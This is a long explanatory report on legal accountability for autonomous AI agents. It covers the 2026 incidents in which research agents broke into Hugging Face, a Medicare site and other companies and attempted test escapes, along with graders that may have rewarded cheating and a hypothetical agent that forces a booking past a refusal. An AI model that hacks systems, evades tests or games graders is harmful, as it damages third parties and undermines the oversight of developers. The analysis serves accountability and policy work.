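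The hospital case is also relevant to the claim that no person chose what an agent did. OpenAI had a second AI model grade the agent's work, and it marked some of the answers correct. Such grades can affect how a model behaves later. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, has argued that OpenAI's earlier training probably rewarded agents for cheating when the grading program failed to detect it. If he is right, nobody at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face, but people did choose the grading method, reduce the safeguards and decide to carry on after the June alarm. This does not establish whether anyone is liable for those choices.

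Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures after OpenAI's admission in July. Their agents had hacked companies during tests in which they were mistakenly given internet access, according to the International Bar Association's 17 September article *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's agents hacked three companies, according to Information Age. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Meta was still investigating in mid-September. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

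Companies had described smaller incidents before these. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that an AI agent helped compile from public documents, includes 21 incidents from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models, 13 of them about Claude Mythos Preview. It also includes three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Adding these figures to OpenAI's 19 cases makes little sense, because the companies don't all count the same things and few of these incidents necessarily involved anyone abroad.

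### Who noticed, and who told whom?

Hugging Face found its intruder within days, while Services Australia never found its own. The wiki posts were discovered by people who were effectively volunteers, reading old edit histories. The victims' resources probably explain much of the difference. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI tools to monitor its systems. Agents will more typically come across systems like a health statistics website, and the warehouse business in country D would be even easier to enter unnoticed.

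The developer can see things that the victim cannot. OpenAI had records of what its agents did and, in many cases, of the reasoning that led them there. In the week before the Sydney hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 processors. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents resulting from its agents' behaviour. Few of them could have forced OpenAI to search its records. Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home may keep no records, and has little reason to publish any they do keep.

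A victim's own records may show what happened without showing who was behind it. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions but could not name the developer. It might eventually have done so, since its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and it had gone to law enforcement. But the two companies settled the question by comparing their findings, which they did because OpenAI's alarm happened to go off three days after Hugging Face made the incident public.

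The speed of notification depended heavily on how OpenAI classified an incident. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the link, but told Services Australia at least 29 days after its own security team had recorded the breach. In a September statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to write up in publications. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident, and was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways".

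This gives a company considerable discretion over a foreign government's affairs. OpenAI judged the severity of the Medicare breach before anyone in Australia could. It was probably right that the breach did less damage than the one at Hugging Face, and Marles agreed that the effects were minor, but he still called the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable. A government may want to know about any intrusion into its health systems, however little the intruder took, because it has to check the damage for itself and answer to its own public.

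Notification can also fail at the receiving end. After OpenAI's message arrived, the Australian government took nine days to get it to the people who deal with national incidents. A staffed phone line that developers knew about might have saved most of that time, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before the message arrived.

### How far can the evidence be trusted?

These cases are few, and nobody knows how representative they are. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but its nineteen reports cover only the cases it found and chose to publish. It had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, so either some reports cover many victims or many smaller incidents remain unpublished. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

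Most of the accounts also come from the companies whose agents misbehaved. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Announcing that a model can break into a well-defended company does advertise the model. There are some outside checks, though. OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour. Hugging Face gave its own account of the attack. The Australian emails establish the September dates independently of OpenAI, but the June and August dates rest on OpenAI's records.

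The cases also do not show how often ordinary commercial agents do such things. The Medicare agent and the main Hugging Face model were internal research models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI maintains that the controls on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, which may well be true, although it is a company's claim about its own product. The claim is less reassuring about other people's agents, because OpenAI expects many models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and whoever runs them can leave the controls out.

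The direct harm was modest. As far as anyone has reported, no patient lost private data, no public service stopped, and much of the harm was the time people spent investigating and repairing systems. The Australian case is therefore better evidence about delay than about damage. It does not show how governments would respond if an agent shut down a hospital. They might move much faster, or be much less willing to share what they knew.

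The number of cases a company discloses is also a poor basis for ranking it against others, because the count depends on how much the company searches for incidents as well as on how its agents behave. OpenAI has published the most cases, which may be because its agents misbehaved more or because it searched more of its records after July.

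## Why is it hard to say who answers for an agent's actions?

In the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so there was little doubt about which company had to answer for the agents' actions. Commercial agents usually involve more parties. In the invented warehouse case, a company in country A built the agent, a freight broker in B deployed it, one of the broker's employees made the request, and a hosting company in C supplied the servers. All of them can truthfully say they never told the agent to get past the availability check on the booking system in D.

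The warehouse owner in D has lost two weeks of orders and wants someone to pay. Some scholars expect a "responsibility gap" in cases like this, because courts look for a person who chose the harm or could have foreseen it, and there may be no such person. Others reply that courts can apply their existing rules on employees, products and dangerous animals to agents. The two sides argue mainly about American law, but many other legal systems offer similar routes to compensation.

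| Route | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused the harm |
| Product liability | The defendant sold a product that was already defective at the time, and the defect caused the harm |
| Liability for employees and others who act for the defendant | Someone acting for the defendant committed a legal wrong while doing the defendant's work |
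| Strict liability | The defendant kept or ran something that the law classes as especially dangerous, and it caused the harm |

### Who had control?

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, describes control over an agent as shared among several people. Developers shape its behaviour through training, deployers choose its safeguards and the setting in which it works, and users decide how far to rely on it. Gervais and Nay want courts to divide responsibility in the same way.

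Responsibility is hard to assign in the warehouse case because better training in A, an approval step in B or a repaired booking system in D would each have prevented the harm, so each party can blame the other two.

Courts have faced this problem before, and one party's negligence does not always excuse another's. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) points to a theory under which someone whose negligence enables another person's negligence can also be liable. After an accident involving one of its semi-autonomous cars, Tesla argued that the driver's negligence cleared the company. Herbosch doubts that such arguments will help developers much, and thinks it would be bad for society if they did, because developers would put effort into highlighting their customers' mistakes instead of making safer systems.

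Court results have been less encouraging for victims. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the makers of automated vehicles had escaped all liability in most American cases. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 death, the first such verdict in the United States over a crash involving its Autopilot system.

### Negligence and unforeseen harm

A negligence claim could fail in the warehouse case for reasons that have little to do with AI. Software developers have recognised duties to make reliable products and explain how to use them. According to Herbosch, deployers have no such general duty. A doctor who uses an agent owes a duty to the patient and a driver owes one to other road users, but the broker in B had no relationship with the warehouse business. A general duty of care also applies where people could suffer physical harm, but nobody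 was physically harmed here. Even where a duty exists, courts sometimes refuse compensation for purely economic loss, which is lost money without an injury or damaged property, so the warehouse owner would have to argue that the overwritten orders were property.

If the claim gets past these obstacles, the court must decide whether anyone was careless. American courts often use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost is lower than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

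Suppose approving every booking would cost the broker $20,000 a year in staff time, and the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $1,000 a year, far less than the cost of preventing it, so the broker was not negligent. But suppose 500 brokers use the same agent. The expected harm is then $500,000 a year, and if the developer in A could prevent it with a filter costing $200,000, leaving the filter out is negligent. The owner would therefore do better to sue the developer than the broker. But the owner has no way to know the 1% figure, while the developer may be able to estimate it from the records of all 500 brokers.

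Agents are unpredictable, so some scholars conclude that developers and deployers cannot foresee the harm agents do. Herbosch replies that a defendant need only be able to foresee the category of harm. For example, a defendant can foresee that a diagnostic tool will misread some scans, even though nobody can predict which ones. But Herbosch assumes that present systems do specific, limited tasks, and he concedes that the argument may weaken as systems become more autonomous.

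That assumption already looks doubtful. The agent that broke into the Medicare website was supposed to be researching medical spending, and a general agent could cause about as many kinds of harm as a person with a computer could. But developers now know much more about what can go wrong. Since OpenAI's disclosures in July 2026, a company would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee an agent forcing its way past an obstacle. Publishing incidents helps later victims prove foreseeability, although it does little for the first ones.

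### Proving the cause

The claimant must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's mistake. This is hard to show with AI because even a carefully trained agent sometimes makes errors. The company in A can admit that it skipped a standard piece of safety training and still deny that the omission caused this particular booking.

Experts could test that denial without understanding how the model works inside. They might give the agent the same task 1,000 times and find that it forces a booking in 30 runs, while a version with the extra training does so in only 6. The training would then have prevented 24 of the 30 forced bookings, which suggests an 80% chance that the lack of it caused the forced booking in D.

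An American civil court requires only that causation be more likely than not, so an 80% probability would be enough. According to Herbosch, some legal systems require close to 90%, so the same evidence would fail there.

If the training would have prevented only 12 of the 30, the probability would be 40% and the owner would normally get nothing, even in an American court. Courts have partly solved this problem in medical cases, where it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. They can award damages for the lost chance, which equal the total harm multiplied by the probability that the mistake caused it. For a loss of $100,000, the warehouse owner would receive $40,000. Herbosch suggests using this approach for AI in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare. He adds that the European Union considered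 presuming that the fault caused the harm once a victim had shown both, but did not adopt the proposal.

To run the test, the experts would also need the same version of the model, the same tools and instructions, and a copy of the booking site as it was that day. The company in A has most of these and the claimant has almost none, so the developer's control over the evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity.

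### Is an agent a product?

A product liability claim could save the owner from proving carelessness, but only if the agent counts as a product. American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service. Herbosch finds the service argument especially strong when the developer runs the system itself and charges for the results, because the developer may never have sold a product. The argument is weaker in the warehouse case, where the company in A built the agent but the broker in B ran it. Herbosch expects courts to classify agents as products eventually, and the EU has revised its product liability directive to include software.

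In the United States, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in 2025 against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used heavily before taking his own life. Gervais and Nay consider the ruling important because the judge examined the product's design without needing to decide whether the chatbot had a mind. They warn against reading too much into it, since the court had not yet decided whether the company was liable.

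The next obstacle is the defect. An agent's bad action is not enough to prove one, because no agent is perfect. Courts recognise three types:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a faulty sensor. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect exists, under the most common test, if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
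- A warning defect exists if the maker failed to give adequate warnings or instructions and the product is not reasonably safe as a result.

Errors that come from an agent's training usually count as design defects, so the claimant has to argue about what was reasonable, much as in negligence. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data, and perhaps inadequate training in general, as a manufacturing defect. That would make developers strictly liable for more errors, but courts would still have to decide what counts as adequate training, which is close to the question of reasonableness that the change is meant to avoid. Product liability would also still not cover purely economic loss, a rule Herbosch says courts apply consistently.

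### Can a company answer for an agent as it does for an employee?

Employers pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers weren't careless. Gervais and Nay want to treat an AI agent's deployer similarly. They argue that people who delegate decisions should bear the risk of how the agent makes them, and that vague instructions increase that risk. The broker's employee asked the agent to secure warehouse space at short notice, and the agent did as it was asked.

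The argument works well for contracts and customer service. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without a person reviewing them. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

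The warehouse case is harder because employers answer for their employees' legal wrongs, and an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong in the usual sense. If a human clerk at the brokerage had forced the booking, the clerk would have acted deliberately, and the owner could have sued the clerk's employer. Courts are generally readier to award damages for purely financial losses when the wrong was deliberate than when it was careless. When an agent forces the booking, nobody has acted deliberately, so the owner may have to rely on negligence and could lose under the economic loss rule. This is perhaps the clearest way that replacing an employee with an agent can leave a victim worse off.

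Gervais and Nay argue that courts could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule, since they regularly attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. They propose five factors: how much initiative the agent showed, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. The warehouse agent would score highly on initiative and persistence because it chose its own method and carried on after a refusal. Reliance would count for little because the owner never dealt with the agent.

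To support the idea, they ran 50 trials in which agents faced one obstacle after another, and none of the agents drifted from its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents made up budget limits and costs that nobody had told them to mention. The experiments were small and artificial, and an AI agent designed, ran and provisionally evaluated them with little human direction, but they show that such behaviour can arise from ordinary instructions. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) go further and call for a standard way to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor, which they say depends on its designers' choices.

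No court has to accept the Stanford paper's factors. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers who admire the paper, point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the factors are not part of any recognised legal test.

It can also be unclear whom the agent works for. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of recent scholarship, describes a developer that secretly configures a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. The customer gives the orders, but the developer influences how the agent carries them out. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law, the law on people who act for others, has no category for them. A court might hold the broker in B responsible for the warehouse booking and ignore the company in A, even though the fault lay in instructions the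 broker never saw.

### The tiger's owner

Strict liability would remove most of these difficulties. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked, as ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports. Under American law, a tiger's owner is liable for what the animal does even if the cage was locked. If courts treated agents the same way, the warehouse owner would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts would still have to decide who counts as the agent's owner, since both the company in A and the broker in B could qualify.

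Herbosch favours strict liability for developers in most cases on economic grounds, because they can do the most to prevent errors and can spread the cost through their prices. He makes an exception for deployers who understood an agent's risks and chose to use it anyway. He would also have society share the cost where an agent benefits many people who don't pay for it, because otherwise developers might withhold useful products.

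A compromise would be to apply the liability rule for dogs to agents. Under American common law, an owner who knows that a dog is abnormally dangerous is strictly liable for the resulting harm, while other owners are usually liable only if they were at fault. Similarly, a developer might be strictly liable once it knew that its model tended to break into other people's systems. This seems fair, but it would give developers a reason to investigate less and publish less, because their own incident reports would be the best proof of what they knew.

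### What if nobody intended a crime?

Criminal courts usually require a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, ranks mental states from purpose and knowledge down to recklessness and negligence. No one at the brokerage wanted the agent to force a booking or knew that it would.

Gervais and Nay think recklessness is more promising. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they do not foresee exactly how the harm will happen. A company might be reckless if it has seen its agents get around security checks and releases them without safeguards. It could not safely avoid learning about the risk either, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

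To convict a developer, prosecutors must prove the mental state that the offence requires. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer "intentionally" without authorisation, so proving that a developer was reckless would probably not be enough. Gervais and Nay suggest new endangerment offences, which could punish people for deploying an agent in a way that creates an unjustifiable risk, even if no harm followed. They accept that a badly drafted offence would discourage useful work and want criminal law to remain a last resort.

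American officials seem even more cautious. FBI director Kash Patel suggested in September 2026 that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that any prosecution over the incidents would face an extremely high burden. A conviction would not bring back the warehouse owner's orders, but a criminal investigation can force companies to hand over evidence that a small business abroad would struggle to get.

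### Is there really a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was concerned with machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do and their operators cannot fully control them. He argued that it would be unjust to blame anyone for an action that nobody had enough control over.

That is an argument about blame, but people can owe compensation without deserving blame. Gervais and Nay use this distinction to argue that an agent's autonomy is a reason to hold the people behind it responsible, because otherwise each of them could escape responsibility by saying that the AI went too far. Herbosch criticizes "technological exceptionalism", the habit of assuming that a new technology needs new law.

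*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially in the liability of model developers.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both expect some victims to go uncompensated. Herbosch thinks developers should generally be strictly liable but admits that present law does not make them so. When a developer has acted reasonably, he writes, the victim bears the whole loss. Gervais and Nay concede that fault-based liability will often be insufficient. The two sides differ over whether autonomy is why victims go uncompensated, and over how much of the law has to change.

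The warehouse case supports Herbosch on most points. The duty of care, the economic loss rule and the shortage of evidence would also be obstacles for victims of many ordinary software faults, and a court can examine what the broker and the developer chose to do. His account is weakest where liability depends on intent, as it does for deliberate wrongs and hacking offences. The Stanford proposal might help there, as might one by Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors that *The Regulatory Review* also describes, but better rules on training data or causation would not. O'Keefe and his co-authors would place legal duties directly on AI agents, which they say should refuse to break the law even when doing so would advance their users' goals. If an agent could breach such a duty, a court could hold its deployer responsible for the breach.

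None of this requires making the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay oppose that idea because nobody can punish or shame an AI system, and people could use its legal status to shift blame from themselves. They note that several American states already let an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A victim could sue such a company but would gain little if it had no money.

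### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from making the simplest excuse, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law changes less than it seems to. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, reports that no defendant was known to have won with the argument, and gives Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. Business groups worried that the bill would also stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. Claimants still have to prove every part of their case. In a California court, the broker in B could not argue that the agent acted alone, but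 it could argue that nobody would have expected the booking, or that the company in A was to blame.

Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that the law assumes a single agent. Suppose the broker's agent had passed the job to a booking agent from a second company, which called a form-filling agent from a third. The first agent marks the request for space as urgent, the second instructs the third to keep trying, and the third alters the request until the site accepts it. No person chose this combination of agents, and each agent may have responded fairly sensibly to the message it received.

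Srinivasan's point that the law does not specify which company loses the defence is less convincing. The law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it probably prevents all three companies from using the AI's autonomy as a defence. But each company can still blame the other two, and the law gives courts no rule for dividing the damages among them.

Older legal doctrines are not much help. Product liability law distinguishes the company that assembles a product from those that supply its parts, but here an agent chose the parts while it was working. Srinivasan suggests several rules, including a presumption that the developer of the co-ordinating agent is mainly responsible.

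The choice of rule matters across borders. Suppose the loss is $90,000, the three companies are equally at fault, and one of them is in a country whose courts will not help. If each company owes only its own share, the warehouse owner recovers $60,000. If the companies are jointly and severally liable, the owner can collect all $90,000 from either of the other two, and the company that pays has to pursue the third. Joint and several liability protects the victim, but it may make companies reluctant to let their agents work with those of unfamiliar foreign firms.

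### What can identifiers and logs prove?

All of these rules require someone to find out what happened. To make that easier, the researcher Alan Chan and his co-authors proposed in 2024 that agents carry identifiers and that the companies running them keep activity logs.

An identifier works somewhat like a number plate. The agent presents a credential that names its deployer and perhaps its developer, with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An action log lists what the agent received, what it did and when. A delegation record shows who gave the agent authority, for what purpose and within what limits. If the agent passes work to another agent, a new entry should show which part of that authority it passed on.

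| Record | What it could show in the warehouse case | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The broker in B ran the agent, and the company in A built it | Whether an attacker had taken control of the agent |
| Action log | The agent saw that there was no free space and then sent a malformed request | Whether better training would have stopped it |
| Delegation record | The employee authorised a booking up to a certain price | Whether the broker should also have restricted the agent's technical access |

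Logs could still help settle the question about training, because experts need them to reconstruct the task and run it again. In a multi-agent case, records of every handoff would show which agent altered the request. Srinivasan says most interactions between agents are opaque and unlogged, and wants regulators to require a record of each handoff that includes the agent's developer, instructions and output.

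Some of the technical work has begun. Srinivasan reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, with identity and authentication among its priorities. A NIST concept paper discusses how to adapt existing identity management methods to agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common formats for recording agents' actions. These efforts could let a company in D read a log from B, but they do not require anyone in B to keep one.

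A bill by the American senator Mark Warner would create such a duty for some agents. According to *The Regulatory Review*, the bill would require them to keep records of their actions and to work under documented, limited authority that the user can revoke. It covers agents that act for consumers, so it might not cover a freight broker's purchasing agent.

Without a duty to keep logs, companies have mixed motives for keeping them, because a good log can show that a company was careful but can also be the best evidence against it. Gervais and Nay suggest that when a company controlled an agent and cannot explain what it did, courts could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. Herbosch expects companies to keep better logs if they have to prove that they did not cause the harm. Either rule would make it risky to keep no records.

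### When the records fail

Identifiers work best for agents that follow the rules. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen passwords and keys, and an investigator who trusted those credentials would have suspected the wrong people. Websites could block agents that lack identifiers, but an agent can pretend to be a person using an ordinary browser. The warehouse's booking system accepted a malformed request, so it might also have accepted one without an identifier.

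Open-weight models leave a larger gap in accountability because someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine can remove the identifier and turn off the logs. Threatening to assume the worst about missing records does not work on a person nobody can find. However, investigators can download an open model and repeat the agent's task without the developer's permission, provided that they know which version the agent used and the user had not modified it.

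When the person behind an agent is hiding, the hosting company in C may be the only one that can help identify them. It probably knows who pays for the server, even if it does not know what the agent was doing. But it may have deleted its records after a few weeks, or the customer may have used a false name. It may also refuse to answer a stranger from D, perhaps for the good reason that C's law protects its customers' privacy.

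Privacy is a problem even when everyone wants to help. The freight agent's log could contain customers' names, the broker's prices and messages from staff. Logs this detailed would attract thieves. Giving every agent a permanent identifier linked to its user would also let a government or an advertiser follow that person from site to site.

The broker could limit the risk by keeping the log and giving an independent body only its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The body would learn nothing about the broker's customers, but if the broker produced the log a year later, a court could check that it was the same file. The court could not tell whether the log had been complete when it was hashed. The warehouse owner would also still have to get the log from the broker, which might require a court in B to enforce an order made in D.

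## Whose courts and regulators can act?

The warehouse owner in D needs a court's help to get the broker's log and any money. The owner must find a court with jurisdiction, establish which country's law applies, obtain evidence held abroad, and enforce a judgment. International instruments exist for each step, but their coverage is patchy.

| Hurdle | Main instrument | Who or what is outside it |
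|---|---|---|
| Court | The EU's Brussels I Regulation | Most claims against companies based outside the EU |
| Applicable law | The EU's Rome II Regulation | Courts in Denmark and outside the EU; defamation and privacy claims |
| Evidence | The 1970 Hague Evidence Convention (civil cases) and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime (criminal cases) | China, India and Russia are outside the Budapest Convention |
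| Enforcement | Brussels I within the EU; the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention more widely | The United States, China and Australia are outside the Hague convention |

Suppose that B and D are EU members, the company in A is American, and C is outside the EU.

### Finding a court

Under Brussels I, the owner can sue the broker in the broker's home country, B, or in the place "where the harmful event occurred". The European Court of Justice interpreted that phrase broadly in a 1976 case about a French mine that had put salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch nursery's plants. The court let the nursery sue either where the salt entered the river or where the damage happened, so the warehouse owner can probably sue in D. Later rulings are stricter about purely financial loss, so the owner should stress that the agent overwrote orders in D. If the booking system's servers are in another country,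 the broker may argue that the damage happened there.

Brussels I mostly leaves jurisdiction over the American developer to D's national law. Many countries let victims sue foreigners where the damage occurred, but American courts are more reluctant. In 2011, the US Supreme Court ruled that a worker who had lost four fingers in a British company's machine could not sue the company in New Jersey, because it had not targeted that state. Such a test is awkward to apply when an agent chose the warehouse in D by itself and nobody at the brokerage or the developer was targeting D.

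The owner could also sue in A, the developer's home country. Courts there have power over the company, but an American judge may decline a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently. After gas from a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' claims back to India. The company settled there for $470 million in 1989.

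### Which country's law applies?

Rome II generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the careless act took place. A court in B would therefore apply D's law to the claim against the broker. The choice of law matters because countries treat purely financial loss differently. French law in principle allows compensation for it when someone's fault caused it, while German and English law usually do not. Britain kept a version of Rome II after leaving the EU, but American states have their own rules.

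Product liability has a separate rule, which applies the law of the country where the injured person lives if someone marketed the product there. Nobody sold the freight agent in D, so the next option is the law of the country where someone acquired it, which suggests B. The owner could then be suing the broker under D's law and the developer under B's over the same booking. Legislators wrote the rule in 2007 for products that people buy, but an agent can do damage in a country where it has no customers.

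Tran points out that compensation standards and the capacity of courts vary widely between countries, so victims can get very different results even when there is a clear rule about which law applies.

### Getting evidence from abroad

In a civil case, the court in D can send a formal request to the authorities in C under the Hague Evidence Convention, if both countries are members. This can take months, and many members refuse broad requests for documents before trial. US law offers a quicker route, which lets a claimant in a foreign case ask a federal court to order a company in its district to produce documents. The judge can agree or refuse. The owner could use this against the developer in A but not against the hosting company in C.

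The most urgent problem is that the hosting company may delete its records within weeks. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty with about 80 parties, including the United States, Australia, Japan and most of Europe, was designed to address this risk. Each party runs a contact point that answers at any hour. Police in D can ask their counterparts in C to have the records preserved for at least 60 days while D prepares a full request for them. A committee of the convention's parties found in 2014 that full requests typically took six to 24 months.

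The warehouse owner cannot call the network, because only the authorities can, and only when they suspect a crime. The convention's offence of illegal access requires intent. At first, police in D could reasonably suspect a human hacker and request the records on that basis. If the records show that an agent acted without anyone intending it, the criminal case may fail just as the evidence becomes useful to the owner. Whether the police can then give the owner that evidence depends on D's law and any conditions C has set.

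A UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, provides for a similar network but needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

### Collecting the money

If the owner wins in D, Brussels I makes the judgment enforceable in B without a new trial. Outside the EU, the obvious instrument is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention. It came into force in 2023, and its members include the EU (except Denmark), Ukraine, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it.

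Membership would not have helped the owner much. For claims like this one, the convention covers death, physical injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property, which does not include overwritten orders. The act or omission that directly caused the harm must also have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment, but the broker made its choices in B and the developer in A. If B were outside the EU but party to the convention, its courts could still refuse to enforce the judgment, unless the broker had accepted the jurisdiction of D's court or another ground applied. The convention also excludes defamation, so it would not have helped the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely implicated in bribery.

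Courts can enforce foreign judgments without a treaty, and most American states do so if the foreign court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair. But the owner has to weigh the cost before suing. Suppose B is outside the EU and the loss is $100,000. A trial in D costs $30,000, and the owner has a 60% chance of winning. Enforcement in B costs another $20,000 and succeeds half the time.

| | Sue in D, then enforce in B | Sue in B |
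|---|---|---|
| Chance of being paid | 60% × 50% = 30% | 50% |
| Expected payment | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected legal costs | $30,000 + 60% × $20,000 = $42,000 | $45,000 |
| Expected result | −$12,000 | $5,000 |

The figures are invented and ignore rules that make the loser pay the winner's costs, but they suggest why a lawyer would first ask where the defendant keeps its money. If legal costs stayed the same, either lawsuit would be worthwhile for a loss of $1 million and neither would be for a loss of $20,000.

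### What changes under the EU's new product liability rules?

The revised EU Product Liability Directive eases some of these problems for consumers. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the agent incidents of summer 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used through the cloud.

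The warehouse owner cannot use the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it does not cover property or data used exclusively for professional purposes. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to other property, and the loss of private data.

Suppose instead that the company in A sells an agent that manages household appliances. The agent switches off a boiler's temperature limit to save its user money and starts a fire in a home in D. The family does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. The court must consider how people could foreseeably use the product, whether it can learn after sale, how it might affect other products, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A maker can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale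 from an update, or from the lack of a security update, while the software remains under its control.

The family must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If the family presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The same applies if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
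- If the family has shown a defect, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume the causal link.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. In most member states, it may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Developers of AI agents may well try this defence.

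Because the maker is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a firm that stores and ships the product can be liable. As a last resort, a seller can be liable if it fails to name a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules work well for physical goods such as a boiler, but an agent that the family downloads from the developer's website may involve no importer, warehouse or shop. The EU AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, with exceptions for some open models, and a court might accept that representative as a defendant. Otherwise the family has to pursue the company in A.

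Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable, so the exemption mainly hurts victims when a private person runs the model.

### What would the AI Liability Directive have added?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims by any victim, including a business. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before the victim sued, and in some cases presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran treats both directives as evidence that legislators had recognised how hard it is for victims of AI to prove their claims.

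The withdrawn proposal would have given the warehouse owner only limited help. A freight-booking agent is probably not high-risk under EU law, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The court could have presumed causation only if the owner had first shown fault and the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The economic loss rule would have remained, since the proposal let each country decide which losses to compensate.

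### How far does the EU AI Act reach?

Regulators can act even when no victim can afford a lawsuit. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is, and to some foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. The company in A sold its agent to a broker in B, so it is within reach even though it never sold anything in D.

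Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission says in an FAQ that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be the deciding factor in placing it in this category, though the Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

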